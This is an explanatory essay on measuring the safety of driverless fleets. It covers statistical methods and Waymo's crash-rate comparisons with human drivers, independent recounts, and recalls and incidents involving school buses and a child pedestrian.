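Treating crashes as independent is reasonable for human drivers, since one driver's lapse rarely causes another's. But in a driverless fleet, a faulty update could affect hundreds of cars on the same day, much as the San Francisco power cut did.

Two hypothetical fleets each average one death per 100 million miles. In the first, the deaths occur one at a time. In the second, a shared fault kills ten people at once, on average every billion miles. The first fleet has a 6% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and the second has a 76% chance. Regulators would have to wait for 2.75 billion miles without a death to bound the second fleet's death rate as tightly as 275 million would bound the first's.

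*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts the conservative method to tests that may not be independent, and applies it to a fleet with millions of miles. In most of its examples, a record that includes some failures can make an assessor nearly certain that the failure rate is acceptably low. This is possible because a few isolated failures are a sign that the tests were varied enough to expose faults, while a perfect record could also come from a car that keeps meeting the same easy conditions.

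### Minor crashes as a guide to deaths

Minor crashes happen often enough that a fleet can measure its rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet needs only 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes, and 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the rate of reported injuries. Police reports miss many crashes, so the true human rates are higher and the distances needed are even shorter.

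Estimating a fleet's death rate from its crash rate assumes that its crashes are fatal as often as human drivers' crashes, which may not be true. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a fleet has 38 crashes per 100 million miles, 80% fewer than human drivers, the same ratio predicts 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles.

There is no good reason to expect driverless cars to have the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers. According to Potter, 30% of US road deaths in 2024 involved a driver over the alcohol limit, and a similar share were related to speeding. A driverless car has no drunk driver and should seldom speed, so its crashes may be less deadly. But it can also make a survivable impact worse, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes than human drivers would still cause more deaths if each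 crash were more than five times as likely to kill.

If the fleet has had 100 crashes, none of them fatal, the zero-event rule limits the share of fatal crashes to 3%, about five times the human share. At 38 crashes per 100 million miles, that gives a limit of 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles. At this crash rate, 100 crashes take 263 million miles, and applying the rule directly to 263 million miles without a death gives the same limit, so counting the crashes adds nothing. Minor crashes can be used to estimate deaths only by assuming a ratio between them, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Serious injuries are a better guide than minor crashes because the step from injury to death is smaller, but data on them takes longer to collect.

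### Why the record doesn't belong to the safety layer

Even a perfect estimate of the crash rate would describe the whole operation, not the planner alone. Let $r$ be the number of trajectories the planner proposes per mile that would end in a crash, and $q$ the fraction of these that the safety layer lets through. Leaving out crashes that the layer causes, the crash rate is $rq$, and miles on the road can be used to estimate only this product. A fleet would crash once every million miles if its planner proposed a collision that often and its safety layer caught none, but also if its planner proposed one every 10,000 miles and the layer caught 99% of them.

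Other factors also affect a real service's crash rate. Better perception lowers both $r$ and $q$. Remote staff may stop a car from entering a junction at the wrong moment. A company can also choose safer routes. If 5% of a city's miles account for 30% of the risk, avoiding those roads cuts the crash rate by about a quarter.

Waymo's 200 million miles are evidence that cameras, lidar and radar work in combination, because all of its cars carry all three. The miles can't show how the cars would have driven without lidar, so Waymo is wrong to argue that they make it "clear" that cameras alone are not enough for safe driving at scale. Its statement that its validation layer is "non-negotiable" has the same weakness. Both claims may well be right, but supporting them requires experiments that remove one part at a time.

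### Separating the layer from the rest

The simplest such experiment switches the layer off in simulation and leaves everything else alone, as SafetyNet's did. It is most informative if developers report the results scene by scene. Here is an invented result for 10,000 scenes:

| | No collision with the layer on | Collision with the layer on |
|---|---|---|
| **No collision with the layer off** | 9,936 | 4 |
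| **Collision with the layer off** | 52 | 8 |

The layer in the table reduced collisions from 60 to 12. It prevented 52 and caused four new ones, perhaps by braking in front of another car. Vitelli and colleagues published only the totals, so readers can't tell whether their layer caused any of the remaining collisions.

Developers can't assume that a reduction measured in simulation will hold on the road, because a simulation like SafetyNet's leaves out perception errors that the planner and the safety layer share. If such errors cause a tenth of real dangers and the layer prevents none of these, a 95% reduction in simulation becomes about 86% on the road.

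Replaying real overrides is more realistic because the scenes come from actual driving, and overrides are far more common than crashes. If 30 out of 1,000 randomly chosen overrides end in a collision when replayed without the layer's intervention, the 95% range for the true share is roughly 2% to 4%. For a layer that steps in once every 100 miles, that means about one prevented collision every 3,300 miles, an estimate a fleet could obtain within days. This method has the same weaknesses as takeover replay and covers only the dangers the layer detected.

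A company with a large fleet could also run an experiment on the road without switching anything off. It would assign two approved versions of the layer to its cars at random, with the same planner, cities and remote staff for both groups. If cars with one version crash once every million miles and cars with the other crash once every two million, each group would need to drive about 37 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. At 4 million miles a week for the whole fleet, that would take a little over four months. If one group's death rate matched that of human driving and the other's was half that, each group would need about 3.4 billion miles.

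## Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Other companies in the United States have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Most public knowledge of driverless crash rates is therefore about Waymo.

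### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crash count with the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes that somebody else caused, but only if something touched the Waymo car.

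| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from a Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human benchmark as exact, so they account for random variation in the counts but not errors in the benchmark.

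The first row is based on only three crashes, and that number could rise. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If two more crashes were counted in this row, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

Only about a fifth of these miles appear in a peer-reviewed comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%) and did not do significantly worse in any crash type. Most of the team works for Waymo. The company applies the same method to its later miles, but peer reviewers haven't checked those results.

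Waymo's current figures also vary widely by type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with any injury:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 12 | 68 | 82% |
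| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Waymo has fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human ones, because Waymo's rates for other crash types are even further below the human rates. The larger share alone is therefore not evidence of needless braking. The table doesn't show how many of the 88 crashes followed a needless stop.

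### Building the human benchmark

The human crash rates are based on police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For example, if human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, the city's average is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that drives half its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5.0, because the average human driver would crash more often on that mix of streets.

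This step matters a great deal, because the human rates differ much more between cities than Waymo's own rates do:

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
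| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's San Francisco record would be a 66% reduction instead of 90% if it were measured against Phoenix's benchmark. San Francisco's streets are probably harder to drive, but an error in the city's benchmark would directly affect the result. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages.

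NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the figure for police-reported injury crashes by 0.68. It does not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The crashed-vehicle rate is the fair comparison for a robotaxi fleet, because a company records its own cars' crashes and miles. Using the human crash rate instead would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as bad, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

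Here is how the injury result moves when one of these choices changes:

| Choice | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| Front-to-rear crashes left out | 0.35 | 3.15 | 89% |
| Each human crash counted once, however many vehicles | 0.67 | 2.09 | 68% |

The last row shows a common mistake. Even with that mistake and without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be 53% lower than the human rate. The difference would disappear only if the human rate were too high by a factor of 5.6. Errors in the benchmark may well change the size of Waymo's advantage, but they seem unlikely to eliminate it.

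### Fault and insurance claims

Counting every crash regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame. The count then includes crashes that no driver in the Waymo car's position could have prevented, such as when someone drives into it while it waits at a red light. Human drivers have such crashes too, so the comparison with them stays fair, but it is a poor measure of how often Waymo's software is at fault.

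A third-party liability claim is a demand for payment made by someone who holds the insured driver responsible. A peer-reviewed study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared such claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers from the same postal areas. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

A follow-up study covering 25.3 million miles found nine property-damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78, and two bodily-injury claims, where they would have had about 26. These are reductions of 88% and 92%. Because there were only two bodily-injury claims, the true reduction in that category could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%. Waymo's page still lists the follow-up as under peer review.

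A claim doesn't establish fault. An injured person may be quicker to claim against a company owned by Alphabet than against a private driver, which would make Waymo look worse. Waymo also took part in both studies, so neither is fully independent.

### An independent recount

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own review of the federal crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds before the crash. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never report. So in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

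Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, since both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had to report the same crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded events off public roads, events with a human driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching the car. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough that someone would probably have called the police.

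Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Based on the count of 64, the 95% range for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% lower rate of injury crashes, which nearly matches Waymo's own figure.

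The results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher. The benchmark may partly explain the smaller difference in San Francisco, because IIHS compared Waymo with driving across the whole urban area and didn't give extra weight to the streets Waymo uses most. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, so its figure and Waymo's 90% don't measure the same thing.

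Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the coders knew that every account described an automated car. But at least two of the three coders had to agree, and they would have had to leave out about 140 reportable Waymo crashes for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is the best evidence so far against the worry that overcautious braking makes driverless cars a hazard to the drivers behind them.

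Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo for mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types, for every company that files federal reports. Its results are consistent with theirs, as intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars. However, a company whose cars crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix, so the method can't establish that a fleet is safe.

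### Objections to comparing with the average driver

The average human crash record includes drunk and distracted drivers, some of them in old cars without automatic emergency braking. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes critics who argue that beating this average mostly proves the value of automatic braking. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the streets as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

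The Swiss Re follow-up addresses fairly well the objection that human drivers have older cars. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. The human group still includes drunk drivers. Society benefits when a robotaxi replaces a drunk driver's trip, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with sober drivers only.

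Waymo says that no public data allow driverless cars to be compared with human ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted the comparison for San Francisco, using estimates for the human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile than those drivers and fewer than Cruise's driverless cars. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human Uber drivers. Both fleets were small when the study came out, so it needs repeating with today's mileage.

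Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes may also partly reflect its empty cars, since a human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state data to show that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is 82%, the same as for injury crashes. This is a good answer for injury crashes overall, but a weaker one for serious injuries, which show a larger reduction than airbag crashes.

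Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, objects to the dashboard as a whole. According to Infobae's summary, he holds that such totals can be used as public relations and to play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo publishes a list of the individual crashes and invites others to redo its calculations, which is more than its rivals do. But the list contains only crashes, so it doesn't answer his objection about other kinds of failure.

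### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, has long argued that driverless fleets have driven too few miles to support claims about deaths.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper report, found one death in the federal records from June 2025 to May 2026. In that crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and a passing car hit him and drove off.

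Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by mid-2026, and in both another road user ran into the Waymo car. At the national rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over 271 million miles. By the formula in the previous section, two fatal crashes over that distance are consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate. If we leave out both crashes because the Waymo car didn't start them, the upper limit falls to 1.1, which is the national rate. We would then also have to leave out crashes that human drivers were in but didn't start, which would lower the benchmark.

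The comparison is rough because the national figure counts people killed on all roads, including rural highways, while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes on city streets. The three crashes with serious injury or death, where 58 were expected, are much stronger evidence. Based on them, Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the size of the reduction is still a guess.

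### Fleets without a published mileage

The same IIHS sample contains 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the remaining companies. These counts can't be used to rank the companies because they mix driverless and supervised driving and don't account for miles driven. The order's reporting form has a field for whether anyone was driving, but its remote operator option covers both staff who steer the car and staff who only respond to its requests for help.

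Tesla's record is the hardest to interpret. Its early robotaxi miles in Austin, driven with an employee aboard as a monitor, should be counted separately from later miles without one. Tesla had the written accounts in its 2025 Austin crash reports withheld as confidential business information. IIHS's method depends on those accounts, so outsiders could not use it to tell a scraped bumper from a serious collision. In August 2025, after Tesla had filed some crash reports months late, NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

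Aurora has driven too few miles for its crash record to support any conclusion. Human drivers nationally have about 3.3 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have 0.8 crashes over Aurora's first 250,000 miles, most of them driven with an observer in the cab, and 0.02 over the roughly 6,000 miles driven with an empty front seat. An average driver should therefore have a clean record over either distance. Baidu's cars in China fall outside the federal order, and the company doesn't seem to publish a crash-by-crash record with a human benchmark.

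In June 2025, NHTSA changed the order to raise the threshold for reporting property damage, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. A fall in reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new rule rather than better driving. The change affects injury crashes less, which is another reason to prefer them.

IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage, and to record airbag and injury data as other federal crash databases do. Waymo supports the recommendations, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Better reporting would be a small burden for Waymo, which already publishes most of this information, and might well make its competitors look worse.

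### Passing stopped school buses

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change interacted badly with this feature. A car would stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drive on to avoid possibly blocking the bus, while children could still be crossing.

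The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to file a recall. By then the police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone.

The Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's letter). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. Waymo declined because it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

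Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

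Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's claim to do better than people may be true. But the November update couldn't have prevented this case, because the remote agent made the error. The software correctly stopped and requested help, and the agent overruled it. A safety case that counts remote assistance as protection also needs to include how often the staff give wrong answers.

By that month the district's count had reached 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, since most of the incidents it knew of came after the update. Waymo said it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times).

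These violations don't appear in Waymo's crash rate, because no car hit anyone. The federal order didn't bring them to light either, and NHTSA opened its first investigation because of media reports. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. Austin and Atlanta schools had recorded a total of 25 violations by the time of the recall, and 25 passes without a collision are compatible with up to an 11% chance of hitting somebody on each pass. If the real chance were one in a thousand, it would take hundreds of such passes before the crash data showed any sign of a problem.

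Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026 for behaviour of this kind. One covered cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it, which could cause a loss of control, according to NHTSA's recall notice. The other covered cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways and continued at speed. Waymo has restricted where and in what weather the cars drive until it has a permanent remedy for each problem.

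### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing the road near her school in Santa Monica. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queueing at a stop sign and ran into the road through the gap in front of that car. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph, and it braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

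The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA opened an investigation within days. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. The investigation covers whether the car used appropriate caution under these conditions.

Waymo said at the time that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it touched her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The federal documents don't confirm either number. If Waymo is right, the car reacted very well. But the comparison assumes that the car and the human driver were both already travelling at 17 mph when the child appeared, so it can't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there.

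Travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 mph could have made a difference. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The car's braking reduced that square from $17^2 = 289$ to $6^2 = 36$, a drop of 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. A slower car would also have approached slightly later, when she would have been somewhere else in the road, so this doesn't prove that 15 mph would have prevented the collision. But it shows that the outcome can depend heavily on whether a planner slows down because a school is nearby or only because a sign requires it.

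The collision should be one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's figures, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. That ratio is excellent, but it averages over all pedestrians at all hours. Seven crashes are far too few to show whether the cars drive as safely around schools at drop-off time as elsewhere.
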